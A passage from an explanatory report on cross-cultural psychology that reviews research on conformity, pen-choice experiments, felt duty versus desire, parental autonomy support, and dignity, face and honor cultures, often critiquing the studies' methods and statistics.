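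I doubt this comparison shows a change over time. The question offered only two answers, green or orange, so someone who clicked without thinking would pick green half the time. The Chinese participants answered in English, and more than half no longer had Chinese nationality, although excluding people who had changed nationality did not alter the overall result.

### Caution as a default

Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008), in *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, argued that East Asians take the common pen to protect their reputations. They called this a default strategy of not offending others, which people follow without conscious calculation unless the situation clearly makes it unnecessary.

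Someone who follows the rule needlessly misses out on a pen. Someone who wrongly ignores it may lose the goodwill of people she depends on. Restraint is worthwhile whenever:

chance of giving offense × cost of giving offense > extra value of the unusual pen

Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman choosing a pen values the unusual one at 1 more than a common one. If she can easily find new friends and would lose 10 by giving offense, she should leave the unusual pen when the chance of offending is above 10 percent. If she can't easily replace her friends and would lose 100, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that groups in societies like Japan's are harder for outsiders to join, which makes exclusion more harmful and caution a better rule when in doubt. This caution can persist even if nobody privately values conformity, because each person has reason to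 be careful as long as others punish carelessness.

To test this, they asked 55 students at Hokkaido University and 50 at the University of Michigan to imagine choosing one of five pens, four of a common color and one of an unusual color. The table shows how many said they would take the unusual pen.

| Imagined situation | Japanese | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about other people choosing | 53% | 70% |
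| Choosing first of five people | 45% | 47% |
| Choosing last of five people | 71% | 72% |
| Buying a pen in a shop | About the same as when choosing last | About the same as when choosing last |

The Japanese students answered the vague scenario much as they did when choosing first, and the Americans answered it much as they did when choosing last. This suggests the two groups had similar tastes but made different assumptions when they weren't told whether anyone else would mind. The Americans were also willing to hold back once they knew others were waiting.

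The national difference in the vague scenario was only just significant (p = .04). With about 50 students in each country, a measured gap of one or two points is compatible with a true gap as large as that scenario's 17 points, so the study does not establish that the difference vanished. Everyone also read the scenarios in the same order, and the contrast between them may have suggested what to answer. To address this, the researchers gave 53 other Japanese participants just one scenario each. Of those choosing first, 38 percent picked the unusual pen, compared with 62.5 percent of those choosing last.

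### Real pens in Japan

Yamagishi and colleagues also let 654 Japanese students take a real pen during other experiments. Some chose from a cup the experimenter held, and others chose alone in a booth. Those in the booth took the unusual pen more often (p = .02), but the reported effect size implies a difference of only about nine percentage points. When the experimenter held the cup, 63 percent of 30 Stanford students took the unusual pen, compared with 35 percent of 126 Japanese students who had done similar tasks. The effect of privacy was therefore much smaller than this 28-point difference between the countries. No Americans chose in the booth, so we don't know how large the difference between the countries would have been in private.

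Hashimoto, Li and Yamagishi (2011), in *Beliefs and preferences in cultural agents and cultural game players*, varied whether anyone else was waiting to choose. They seated 61 Japanese students, usually two at a time, at either end of a row with three people secretly working for the researchers. The student at one end chose first from a cup of five pens and passed it on. The cup was empty when it reached the other end because one of the helpers had secretly taken two pens. The experimenter then gave the last student a fresh cup with the same mix of colors, which showed the student that the unusual pen was not simply a popular color that everyone else had picked.

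Only 2 of the 30 students who chose first took the unusual pen, compared with 15 of the 31 who chose last. Both groups chose in front of other people. A student who simply disliked standing out should have avoided the unusual pen whether choosing first or last, but many students took it when nobody was left to choose after them. This is the best evidence in the pen research against a general preference for fitting in. However, the researchers tested no Americans, so the result can't show that the two countries have the same tastes.

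In a second experiment, 106 residents of Sapporo with an average age of 47 chose a pen at a reception desk. Two-thirds took a pen of the more common color, about what random choice would produce. Those who took the common color scored higher on a questionnaire about being wary of others (4.69 versus 4.09) and on one about feeling watched or criticized (2.42 versus 1.97). Neither independent nor interdependent self-construal was related to which pen they took. Among the students who chose last in the first experiment, those who took the unusual pen had scored higher on interdependence.

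### What people want and what they think others want

Choosing a pen is a small matter, so researchers have also asked what kind of person people want to be. Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2014) asked American and Japanese participants to evaluate a typically independent person and a typically interdependent one, estimate how others would evaluate each, and say which they would rather act like. Both groups preferred to act like the independent person. Only the Japanese showed what the researchers call a preference-expectation reversal, preferring independence themselves but expecting others to think better of the interdependent person.

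In *Interdependence in a Japanese cultural context* (Hashimoto, 2019), Japanese participants said privately that they preferred independence but expected others to be interdependent. When they had to describe their own behavior publicly, they called themselves interdependent. *Do Chinese individuals prefer interdependence?* (Iwata and Shimizu, 2026) reports a similar reversal in an online survey of 144 Chinese participants. If these private answers are sincere, many people in both countries are mistaken about what those around them prefer.

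These findings count against the idea that people in Japan simply want to be interdependent. But people can want to act independently in general without wanting to go their own way in a particular decision. The student might admire people who follow their own plans and still want to become a doctor because her parents hope she will.

Zou, Tam, Morris and colleagues (2009), in *Culture as Common Sense*, tested whether people's personal values or their beliefs about their compatriots better explain cultural differences. In their first study, they reanalyzed answers from 235 students at Arizona State University and 270 at the University of Silesia in Poland. The students had imagined that a soft drink company asked them to take part in a survey. Some said how likely they would be to agree if all their fellow students had agreed, and if none had. Others said how likely they would be to agree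 if they themselves had always agreed to such requests, and if they never had.

The Polish students were swayed somewhat more by their peers, and the Americans by their own past behavior. The two groups did not differ in how much they personally valued collectivism, which means putting a group's goals before one's own. But the Poles thought collectivist behavior was more common in their country than the Americans thought it was in theirs.

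Within each country, students who thought such behavior was common were more influenced by their peers (r = .24 in the United States and .32 in Poland). Students' own values were barely related to how much their peers influenced them (r = .08 and .10). The questionnaire measured both perceived commonness and personal values rather imprecisely, but the difference in precision was too small to explain the gap between these correlations.

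The beliefs in this study were about how often people act in collectivist ways, not about what others approve of (injunctive norms). A student might follow her peers because she thinks they would disapprove if she didn't, or because she assumes they know something about the survey. Zou and colleagues also make the more modest claim that, in their research as a whole, perceived consensus explained cultural differences as much as personal views did.

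### Agreeing with a wrong answer

The largest body of evidence on conformity across countries comes from a task in which hardly anyone could prefer the majority's answer for its own sake. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a participant had to say which of three lines matched another in length. The others in the group worked for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer.

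In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) pooled 133 experiments of this kind with 4,627 participants, mostly students, in 17 countries. On average, participants gave the majority's answer on 29 percent of the trials in which the majority was wrong. Conformity had fallen in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in more collectivist countries. A country scoring 50 points lower on an index of individualism, based on surveys of a multinational company's employees, would be expected to show about 0.35 standard deviations more conformity. For comparison, the average effect of the majority was 0.92 standard deviations.

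The evidence from outside the United States is thin. American researchers ran 97 of the 133 experiments, and ten countries had only one each. The five experiments in Japan don't show that conformity is especially high there. In one of them, students conformed less than Americans had in a similar study, and some deliberately went against the majority. Another found much more conformity among friends than among strangers, as one would expect if people worry most about those they will see again. But a third experiment compared three kinds of relationship and did not find the expected differences.

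One result fits poorly with an explanation based on reputation. Bond and Smith expected less conformity when participants believed the majority would not learn their answers, but they found no significant difference. Only 14 of the experiments hid participants' answers from the majority, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. FORRT's *Conformity* describes replications by Mori and Arai (2010) and Franzen and Mader (2023), which came too late for this analysis.

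Someone who calls a short line long because everyone else did has probably complied. A higher rate of such answers in collectivist countries shows at most that people there more often go along with a group when they have reason to think it is wrong, not that they enjoy agreeing.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a woman in Sapporo is offered several orange pens and one green one, and she takes an orange one. The table compares how she would be expected to choose in other situations if she likes common things and if she was just being cautious.

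| Changed circumstance | If she likes common things | If she was being cautious | Evidence from Japanese participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses in private | Still takes orange | Takes green more often, if she likes it | The unusual pen became somewhat more popular |
| Nobody else is waiting to choose | Still takes orange | Takes green more often, if she likes it | The unusual pen became much more popular |
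| Someone asks her afterwards which pen she likes | Says orange | Says green, if she feels free to be honest | Neither Yamagishi's nor Hashimoto's team reported asking |

In the last test, the question would have to be anonymous, because a cautious woman may say she likes the pen she took if the researcher asks her in person. Another difficulty is that stating a preference can change how people feel about what they chose. In *Express Yourself* (2007), European Americans became more invested in a choice after expressing it, while East Asian Americans did not. Comparing the two groups' answers afterwards could therefore exaggerate how much they differed when they chose.

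The evidence suggests that people in Japan choose common pens out of caution rather than because they like common things. It is weaker on whether Japanese and American tastes are the same, because when the researchers removed the reasons for caution, they compared the two countries only in imagined scenarios. They also did not retest the abstract figures, which are harder to explain by caution because liking an unusual figure leaves nobody else without one. A defender of the caution explanation could say that people carry the habit into such tasks. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that people can both absorb their culture's values and adjust to how others will react.

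Cautious people may still choose what they like when others are present. The subtle social cues in *Do You Always Choose What You Like?* made Japanese participants more likely to do so. That result is compatible with the pen experiments if people hold back mainly when someone else might want the same thing.

### Is restraint only fear for one's reputation?

Yamagishi and Hashimoto treat leaving the unusual pen as a way for a person to avoid being disliked. In this report's terms, that is compliance, even if she does it from habit. But she might leave the pen because she thinks it would be selfish to take the only one of its kind when four people are waiting. She would then be acting on a duty she endorses, and she may not want to be released from it.

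The experiments don't separate these motives well. Students held back far more when others were waiting to choose, as both a considerate person and a fearful one would. The modest effect of privacy suggests that fear of being seen was only part of the reason, though students in the booth might have worried that the experimenter would check the cup afterwards. The questionnaire results from Sapporo support the fear explanation, since the people who took common pens were warier of others, but they could also have been considerate.

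The reputation argument is also harder to apply to families. Yamagishi and colleagues expect people to be most careful where lost relationships are hard to replace. The student can't replace her parents, whether she lives in Sapporo or Michigan. The argument therefore gives less reason to expect a large national difference in how daughters respond to their parents' hopes than in how travelers choose a pen.

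## Can doing one's duty be satisfying in itself?

A person who leaves the only green pen for others because taking it would be selfish may be perfectly happy with an orange one. The psychologist Buchtel (2011) met a similar attitude while teaching at a high school in Hunan, China. When she thanked her students for their help, they replied, "Oh, it's just my duty," with the kind of smile she associated with "My pleasure!" She felt quite insulted. To an American or a Canadian, helping out of duty can suggest that the person would rather not have helped. The misunderstanding later led to her doctoral thesis.

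Joan Miller, an American psychologist who has compared Indians and Americans since the 1980s, thinks the suspicion that doing one's duty means setting one's real self aside is cultural. On her account, many Hindu Indians see helping family and friends both as a moral duty that comes with their role and as something they want to do. She connects this with the Hindu idea of *dharma*, which covers both a person's duty and her own nature, so someone who thinks this way has no reason to see the two as opposed.

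### Duties that do not depend on liking

Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990) asked children and adults in India and the United States to judge people who had failed to help their own child, a friend or a stranger. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor. Indians tended to see the failure as a moral matter in every case. Americans tended to do so only when a life was at stake, or when a parent ignored a child's moderately serious need.

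People can consider something a duty and still give priority to something else, so Miller and Bersoff (1992) asked people about conflicts between justice and duties to friends and family. In one of their stories, a man has to deliver the rings for his best friend's wedding, but someone has stolen his wallet. He can get there in time only by stealing a train ticket from a stranger's coat. Most Indians thought the duty to the friend or relative should come first in such conflicts, while Americans more often put justice first. The Indians were more willing to excuse a theft, so they were not more obedient to rules in general.

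In a 1998 study, Miller and Bersoff varied whether the people involved liked each other. Americans thought someone had less moral responsibility to help a brother or a colleague if the two had little in common and did not get on. Liking made no such difference to the Indians' judgments. This finding matters for the student who enrolls in medicine because if she would help her parents just as much in a year when they were barely speaking, affection cannot be the whole explanation, and endorsed duty becomes more likely.

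All three studies concern what people think is right. A person can sincerely believe she must help a brother she dislikes and still be miserable while doing it.

### Does an expectation spoil the help?

In 1994, Miller and Bersoff came closer to measuring desire by asking Americans and Indians how willing a helper seemed. The helper owed the other person a favor in some cases and nothing in others. Americans thought a helper who was returning a favor had less desire to help, while Indians saw both as equally willing.

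Psychologists call the Americans' inference discounting. When one reason is enough to explain an act, people give less weight to other possible reasons. This is often sensible. If a father threatens to stop paying his daughter's fees unless she studies medicine, her enrollment is weaker evidence that she loves medicine. But an expectation is a reason to doubt someone's willingness only if expectations and wishes usually conflict. Where people grow up wanting what others expect of them, an observer who discounts will underestimate how willing they are.

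Miller, Das and Chakravarthy (2011) compared how people feel about helping when family or friends strongly expect the help and when they do not. Americans associated expected help with less satisfaction and less sense of choice, while Indians associated similar levels of both with the two kinds of help. A stronger sense of duty also went with more satisfaction among Indians, but not among Americans. Miller's group writes in *A Cultural Psychology of Agency* that Indians report high satisfaction both when they act autonomously and when they fulfill social expectations.

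The Indians found duty about as satisfying as spontaneous help, not more satisfying, and if their answers to both questions were near the top of the scale, there was little room for a difference to appear. The result is compatible with Savani's finding that Indians describe fewer of their actions as choices, because Savani compared Indians with Americans, while Miller compared Indians who faced an expectation with Indians who did not. A person may seldom think of her actions as choices and still feel no less free when her brother expects her help.

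### When "should" and "want" go together

Janoff-Bulman and Leggatt (2002) asked Latino and Anglo-American students how much they felt they should do various things for other people, and how much they wanted to. Obligation and desire were more closely aligned among the Latino students. Both groups were studying in the United States, so differences between national school systems or economies are less likely to confound the comparison than in most of this research.

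Buchtel and colleagues (2018) tested the same idea with people of Western European heritage and people of Confucian heritage, such as Chinese participants. In the first study, 529 people judged others who acted from obligation or from their own wishes. Western participants rated those who acted from obligation less favorably, relative to those who acted from their own wishes, than Confucian-heritage participants did. This matches Buchtel's reaction in Hunan.

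The other two studies, with 200 and 244 people, used daily diaries and samples of everyday situations. Confucian-heritage participants reported more overlap between what they felt obliged to do and what they wanted to do, and they associated obligation with more positive emotions. In both groups, acting on one's own wishes was associated with positive emotions.

A close match between "should" and "want" does not show which comes first. A student who feels she should visit her grandmother, and also wants to, may want to go because it is right, because her mother hopes she will, or because she loves her grandmother and has come to see a pleasant habit as a duty. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change either the "should" or the "want" and see whether the other changes too, for example by having the mother say that a phone call would be enough.

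### Must a duty be internalized first?

Self-determination theorists accept that people can be glad to do their duty, and they explain this by internalization, the process by which a person comes to accept other people's demands as her own. They hold that everyone, in every culture, needs autonomy, which means endorsing what one does. In their view, fulfilling a duty satisfies this need only to the extent that the person has internalized the duty.

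They also argue that autonomy is compatible with close ties. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish autonomy from independence, which means not relying on others. A daughter who willingly lets her parents guide her is dependent but autonomous. In *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013) similarly distinguish whether adolescents decide for themselves from whether they endorse how they act.

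In the best-known cross-cultural test, *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, Chirkov, Ryan, Kim and Kaplan (2003) studied why 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States followed various cultural practices. They predicted that people in different cultures would internalize different practices, but that those who followed them for more autonomous reasons would have higher well-being everywhere. The results supported this link in all four countries. People had also internalized "horizontal" practices, which treat others as equals, more than "vertical" ones, which involve deferring to rank. If that holds for families, a duty to help a friend should be easier to internalize than a duty to obey one's father.

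Miller and Buchtel doubt that a duty has to start outside the person. Buchtel and colleagues contrast two everyday theories of motivation. In the first, relative autonomy, an act is more truly a person's own the less obligation motivates it. In the second, Confucian role ethics, a person becomes herself by filling her roles well, so obligation can be part of her agency. Markus similarly writes that motivation in most of the world involves "being receptive to specific others, realizing expectations" and following norms. On this view, a girl who has always thought of herself as her parents' daughter never had a separate set of wishes that had to be reconciled with her duties.

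Much of the evidence fits both self-determination theory and Miller's view. If Indians are satisfied when they do what their families expect, a self-determination theorist can say that they have internalized the expectation. That explanation needs evidence of internalization other than the satisfaction itself. Chirkov and colleagues address this problem by measuring people's reasons separately from their well-being. But Miller would also expect people who endorse their duties to be happier than people who resent them. The correlation Chirkov and colleagues found is evidence against the claim that autonomy is a purely Western concern, but Miller's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

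The findings of Buchtel and colleagues are more useful for separating the two views, and they give some support to each. Acting on one's own wishes went with positive emotions in both groups, as expected if autonomy is a universal need. But Confucian-heritage participants felt less opposition between obligation and their own wishes than Western participants did. This raises a problem for the autonomy index that Bao and Lam used in Hong Kong, which subtracts points for acting to avoid shame or trouble. A girl who says she would be ashamed to neglect her parents may be describing pressure or how much she sees the duty as her own, but the index counts her answer as pressure in both cases.

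Self-determination theorists could fairly answer that a well-written questionnaire would count willing duty among the autonomous reasons, in line with their theory. That would leave a much narrower dispute. Both sides would agree that the student can be satisfied by doing what she ought, but they would still disagree about whether she first had to take the duty in from outside. To find out, researchers would need to follow children from an early age, asking each year whether they help because someone makes them. If Indian children who become willing helpers usually pass through a reluctant stage, internalization describes their development well, but if many never do, Miller is right that the theory adds a step.

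### Parents who listen and parents who decide

The dispute matters to parents because self-determination theorists advise them to support their children's autonomy, which could mean hearing the child out or letting her decide. *Parental Autonomy Support in Two Cultures* (Marbell-Pierre, Grolnick and colleagues, 2019) tested whether both practices help in a country where elders usually make the decisions. The researchers surveyed 156 pupils at a public school in Accra, Ghana, and 245 at two public schools in the northeastern United States. The pupils' average age was just under 13. Of the American pupils, 38 percent identified as Euro-American and 33 percent as Hispanic.

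One group of questions asked whether parents listened and took the child's point of view ("My parents care about how I feel and what I think"). The other asked whether they left decisions to the child ("My parents allow me to decide things for myself"). In both countries, pupils whose parents listened found them less controlling, had a higher opinion of themselves, enjoyed schoolwork more and were less depressed.

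In the United States, pupils who were allowed to decide more for themselves saw their parents as less controlling (a standardized effect of −.48, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one). They were also more engaged at school (.26), had higher self-esteem (.25) and were less depressed (−.20). In Ghana, none of these four links was statistically significant, and the link with perceived parental control was close to zero.

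Weaker measurement in Ghana might have produced this by itself. When the statements in a scale agree poorly with one another, the scale is a noisy measure, and noise shrinks correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first scale × reliability of second scale)

The decision scale had a reliability of .84 in the United States and .60 in Ghana, and the control scale had reliabilities of .85 and .72. The simple correlation between the two scales among the Americans was −.38, which implies a true correlation of about −.45. The same true correlation in Ghana should have produced an observed one of about −.30. The observed correlation was within .07 of zero, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it. For school engagement, the same calculation predicts a correlation in Ghana of only about .19, which could more easily have gone undetected in a sample of 156.

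The Ghanaian pupils apparently did not feel bossed about just because their parents made decisions for them. Marbell-Pierre and colleagues describe earlier research in which some Ghanaian children took statements about being left to decide as signs that parents did not care. If the student's parents had told her to study whatever she liked, she might have thought they did not care, while a girl in Massachusetts would have thought they trusted her.

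Marbell-Pierre and colleagues also measured self-construal directly, as Matsumoto had asked researchers in this field to do. They asked pupils how far they saw their parents as part of themselves. Among pupils who saw their parents this way less, being allowed to decide was strongly linked to seeing parents as less controlling (−.51). The link was weaker among the other pupils (−.22), and those of them who decided more were slightly less engaged at school. Self-construal did not explain the difference between Ghana and the United States, so something else must matter. The researchers suggest respect for elders and hierarchy.

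There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Only about 27 percent of the families approached in Accra took part, compared with about 56 percent in the United States. The paper also gives the range of the self-construal scale as 1 to 5 but reports averages of 5.12 and 6.20, so either the range or the averages must be wrong. And since the pupils answered everything on one occasion, parents may have listened more to children who were already cheerful and hardworking because those children were easy to listen to.

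Marbell-Pierre and colleagues think their results reconcile the two sides. Having one's views heard seems to matter in both countries, as self-determination theorists claim, but being left to decide does not seem to matter in both, as cultural psychologists claim. That conclusion is reasonable for parenting, but the study could not settle whether duties need internalizing. The pupils rated reasons for doing schoolwork, including "because I'd feel ashamed if I didn't" and "because doing school work is important to me". These two kinds of reason distinguish a duty someone feels pressured to do from one she has accepted. In Ghana, reliability was .29 for the reasons to do with shame and guilt and .47 for those to do with importance, so the researchers dropped both. Either the wording suited Ghanaian children badly, or they do not divide their reasons in that way.

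### Do people report the satisfaction they are supposed to feel?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from self-reports. An Indian participant who believes that a good sister is glad to help may answer that she would be glad, whatever she would actually feel when helping her brother. Buchtel's students may have smiled because it was polite to smile at a teacher. People with little power in a family have another reason to say they are content.

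Hopwood, Flato and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of Latino and Anglo Socially Desirable Responding*, found that 143 Latino respondents scored higher than 93 Anglo respondents on some measures of giving socially approved answers. If Latino students think they ought to want to help, this tendency could raise both their "should" and "want" ratings and make the two look more alike. Hopwood and colleagues didn't study Janoff-Bulman and Leggatt's participants, so we can't tell how much the tendency affected those participants' ratings.

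The same doubt applies to the Americans' answers. In a culture that admires help given freely, a man may be reluctant to admit that he enjoyed driving his mother to the hospital because it was his duty as her son, and may say instead that he did it because he felt like it. American answers could therefore understate the satisfaction of duty while Indian answers overstate it, which would make the true difference smaller than the reported one.

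Diaries solve part of the problem because researchers can compare the same person's reports on different days. Suppose a woman always rates her mood two points too high. If she reports 8 on days when she acts from duty and 6 on other days, her true ratings are 6 and 4, and the difference is still two points. The method fails if she exaggerates only on the days when she acts from duty, because she thinks she should be happy then.

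### What can researchers measure besides answers?

The clearest behavioral evidence comes from Tripathi, who argues that people's reports of their own motivation are unreliable. American and Indian corporate professionals judged the quality of posters in a voluntary online task, and the researchers recorded how much work they did and for how long. Instructions that stressed the workers' autonomy made the Americans do more and the Indians do less. In a second study, participants evaluated messages meant to motivate workers. Americans preferred a message about autonomy to one about obligation far more than Indians did.

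This is the most difficult result here for the claim that supporting autonomy motivates people everywhere. Self-determination theorists could reply that the instructions offered independence rather than autonomy, and that the Indian professionals took "it's up to you" to mean that the task was unimportant, much as some Ghanaian children took freedom to mean neglect. They may well be right, but if they decide which messages support autonomy only after seeing which ones work, no experiment could count against the claim. They need to say beforehand what an autonomy-supporting message would be in Bangalore.

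Markus describes a related result, in which Asian American students solved more items after thinking about their mothers. Performance is harder to fake than a rating but, as with the anagrams, it does not show enjoyment. Tripathi's task gives slightly better evidence of enjoyment, because nobody had to continue.

Hartanto, Lau and Yong (2020), in *Culture moderates the link between perceived obligation and biological health risk*, note that feeling obliged to meet the expectations of family, friends and society can harm physical health. They compared signs of inflammation and cardiovascular risk in the United States and Japan, and found that the link between obligation and these risks differed between the two countries. People can't change a blood test result to match what is expected of them, as they can an answer on a questionnaire. However, participants still had to report how obliged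 they felt, and inflammation is affected by diet, sleep and money as well as by resentment. Such measures could show that duty harms health more in one country than in another, but not that anyone enjoys doing it.

A more direct test would release people from a duty and see whether they still wanted to do it. A researcher could arrange for a brother to find other help, tell his sister privately that he no longer needs her, and see whether she goes anyway or seems disappointed. If she had only been complying, she should be relieved, but if she thought of helping as part of being his sister, she might feel replaced. The test would miss some willing helpers, because they can also be glad to have the evening free.

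## What changes when self-worth depends on how others judge you?

A sister may keep helping her brother after he has told her she no longer has to, because their relatives would respect her less if she stopped. If her worth as a person doesn't depend on what others think, losing their respect would be unpleasant but wouldn't diminish it. But if her worth partly consists of their respect, she would lose more by stopping, and meeting their expectations lets her keep something she values.

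### Dignity, face and honor

Leung and Cohen (2011), in *Within- and between-culture variation*, distinguish cultures of dignity, face and honor by where a person's worth comes from. They call each a cultural logic, a set of beliefs, values and practices that fit together for the people who live by them. The table follows accounts of these logics in a handbook chapter by Uskul, Cross and colleagues and in a survey by Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024), *Are Mediterranean societies "cultures of honor?"*.

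| | Dignity | Face | Honor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of worth | Everyone is born with it, in equal measure | Others grant it to people who fulfill their roles in a hierarchy | A person claims it, and others have to recognize the claim |
| Can a person lose it? | Not easily | Yes, by breaking norms or disappointing expectations | Yes, and it is hard to recover |
| What restrains bad conduct | Guilt, backed by the law | Concern for harmony, humility and rank | Shame, and fear of retaliation |
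| Who deals with an offense | The state | The group or a superior | The person offended |
| Where psychologists expect it | North America, northwestern Europe | East Asia | The Mediterranean, the Middle East, Latin America, the southern United States |

The usual explanation for honor cultures begins with herding. A thief can drive off a herd overnight, and in thinly populated country there may be no police to stop him. A herder is safer if everyone believes he will avenge even a small wrong. He also needs people to trust his word, so the same code requires him to repay gifts and favors.

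These are ideal types, and every society contains all three to some degree. An American may believe that all people have equal worth, defer to her boss in meetings and still be unable to ignore an insult to her mother. Individuals also differ in how fully they accept the prevailing logic of their society.

### Taking in other people's opinions

In *The Jury and Abjury of My Peers*, Kim, Cohen and Au (2010) compared people in Hong Kong and the United States in three experiments. The Hong Kong participants let other people's judgments shape how they privately saw themselves, especially when they knew that others were aware of those judgments. The American participants tried not to let others define them.

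Suppose the student's teachers and aunts all say she would make a good doctor. If these results apply here, a student in Hong Kong is more likely than one in Chicago to come to believe it. Medical school would then fit her own idea of herself as well as her family's. She might still not want to go, because people can be good at work they dislike.

Accepting others' judgments can also be sensible. A teacher who has taught hundreds of pupils may know better than an eighteen-year-old student whether she could cope with studying medicine. If the student changes her mind because of the teacher's judgment, she is learning about her abilities, whether or not her self-worth depends on the teacher's respect.

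The thesis *Self-Awareness and Ethical Behavior in Face and Dignity Cultures* reports that making Chinese participants more aware of how they appeared to others reduced cheating, but making them more privately self-aware did not. Making Americans more aware of how they appeared to others did not reduce cheating. The Chinese participants may have complied because they feared exposure. They may also have cared about being honest people and thought of honesty as something one shows to others.

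### An insult in a hallway

The best-known experiments on honor took place at the University of Michigan and were reported in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996). The researchers recruited white male students and counted as southerners those who had lived in the southern United States for at least six years. Each student carried a form down a narrow hallway. In the insult conditions, a man secretly working for the researchers bumped into him and called him an "asshole".

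In the first experiment, observers judged that 65 percent of the insulted northerners were more amused than angry, and that 85 percent of the insulted southerners were at least as angry as amused. The next two experiments gave inconsistent results for emotion, possibly because the students had to chew gum and stay silent.

The table compares insulted students with those who walked down the hallway undisturbed. In the story task, the students wrote an ending to a scene in which a man makes advances to someone else's fiancée.

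| Measure | Students in experiment | Southerners: undisturbed / insulted | Northerners: undisturbed / insulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with an injury or a threat of one | 83 | 20% / 75% | 55% / 41% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 173 | 42% / 79% | 39% / 33% |
| Rise in testosterone | 173 | 4% / 12% | 4% / 6% |
| How domineering the student seemed to someone he met afterwards | 148 | 2.95 / 3.90 | 3.35 / 3.61 |

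In the third experiment, a second man, 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighing 250 pounds, then walked straight toward the student. Tables lined the hallway, so either he or the student had to give way. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was 108 inches away on average, compared with 37 inches for those who had. The insult had little effect on when northerners stepped aside.

The evidence on hormones is weaker than its fame suggests. Cohen and colleagues tested whether insulted southerners differed from the other three groups combined. The theory also predicts that the insult should affect southerners more than northerners, which requires a different comparison:

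extra effect on southerners = (insulted − undisturbed southerners) − (insulted − undisturbed northerners)

The difference between the two differences is (79 − 42) − (33 − 39), or 43 percentage points, for cortisol and (12 − 4) − (6 − 4), or 6, for testosterone. If the researchers divided the students evenly among the conditions, the test statistics are only about 1.2 for cortisol and 1.0 for testosterone, and about 2 would be significant. The test statistic for seeming domineering is about 1.6. The story endings pass this stricter test.

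The students also came from well-off families, and most of the southerners had left the South to study. Cohen and colleagues suspected that regional differences would be larger in more typical samples, but they did not test this.

### A damaged reputation and an undamaged self

In the third experiment, Cohen and colleagues also asked each student to guess what someone he had just met thought of him, and offered $100 for the most accurate guess. When this person had witnessed the insult, southerners guessed that he considered them less manly, courageous and tough, while northerners' guesses hardly changed. The insult had no detectable effect on how either group rated themselves on these qualities.

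The southerners apparently thought they had lost standing in someone else's eyes, but not that they were any less brave. This dependence differs from the kind Kim and colleagues found in Hong Kong, where other people's judgments changed how participants saw themselves. A man who knows he is brave may want others to know it too, which gives him a reason to act if they doubt him. But the students may have been reluctant to admit to a researcher that the insult had shaken them.

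In the second and third experiments, whether anyone else saw the insult made little difference to most measures. If the men were reacting only to lost standing, an insult without witnesses should have had less effect. Responding to an insult may have become a habit, or a standard the men held themselves to. Either would count against the idea that they acted only to impress an audience, although the man who insulted them was also an audience.

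### The same attitude can predict different conduct

Leung and Cohen ran two experiments with participants from honor, face and dignity cultures. The research centered on people's attitudes to violence in defense of honor and whether they saw worth as inborn or granted by others. The type of person who was most helpful and honest in one culture was the least so in another.

According to Uskul and colleagues, Latinos and white southerners in the United States who more strongly favored retaliating after an insult were also more likely to return a favor. White northerners showed no such link. A southerner who believes in reciprocating may apply that belief to both kindness and injury. In the North, approval of retaliation is not part of a shared code about what people owe each other, so it need not go with generosity.

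A researcher who knows that a man approves of hitting people who insult him can't tell how considerate he is without also knowing what that attitude means where he lives. Similarly, a man who conforms by repaying every favor may be fulfilling a duty he endorses or protecting his reputation. Leung and Cohen argue that in honor cultures the obligation to repay can be so strong that people don't consider what they lose by meeting it, so his willingness to bear a large loss would not show that he enjoys repaying.

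### Do the three types hold up when measured?

For years, researchers mostly compared two countries at a time, labeling one an honor culture. Vignoles, who led the study of seven dimensions of selfhood described earlier, joined Uskul, Cross and others to test these labels. They surveyed 2,942 students in 11 societies and 5,471 adults in 14 societies around the Mediterranean, in East Asia and in the English-speaking West. Participants rated their own values and those they thought were normal in their society.

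The face and dignity labels fit what people perceived. East Asian groups rated face values as more normal in their societies than other groups did, and Anglo-Western groups did the same for dignity values. Middle Eastern and North African groups saw honor values as most normal, followed by southeastern European groups, but the honor ratings of Latin European groups, from Spain and Italy, were comparable to those of the Anglo-Western and East Asian groups. Vignoles and colleagues conclude that calling all Mediterranean societies honor cultures is too simple.

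This affects how to read earlier work, because psychologists have often treated Spain as a typical honor culture. A country can emphasize one part of honor without the others. In a 2002 study, Spanish and Dutch students differed in their concern for family reputation but not significantly in their concern for moral integrity or masculine honor.

Vignoles and colleagues also tried to explain some differences that Uskul's team had found between Mediterranean participants and others. For example, Mediterranean participants more often remembered events as an onlooker would have seen them. The honor values that people thought were normal around them statistically accounted for several of these differences, but their own honor values did not. Beliefs about other people were also more informative than personal values among the Polish and American students who imagined the soft drink survey. But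 societies that differ in honor norms also differ in religion, income and the reliability of their courts. And because the study measured memory, emotion and self-image, it doesn't show why anyone met a particular expectation.

The three logics are useful for describing what people see as normal around them, but much less reliable as labels for whole countries.

### What recognition gives people, and what it costs them

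Where self-worth depends on recognition, a person who does what others expect gets a real benefit in return. Turkish participants were more likely than northern Americans to mention praise or appreciation from others when describing how someone could gain honor. Recognition can also have practical value. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, by Nisbett and Cohen, employers received letters from job applicants who said they had killed someone in a conflict over honor. Southern and western companies replied more understandingly than northern ones.

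People in dignity cultures also like praise, and Uskul and colleagues doubt that anyone can form a view of herself entirely without others. But cultures differ in what a refusal means. If the student turns down medicine, a family that thinks in terms of dignity may be disappointed but has no reason to think she is worth less. A family concerned with face or honor may believe that both she and they have lost standing. She may want to avoid that loss because she cares about their good name, which would be a relational preference, or because she dreads what they would do, which would be compliance.

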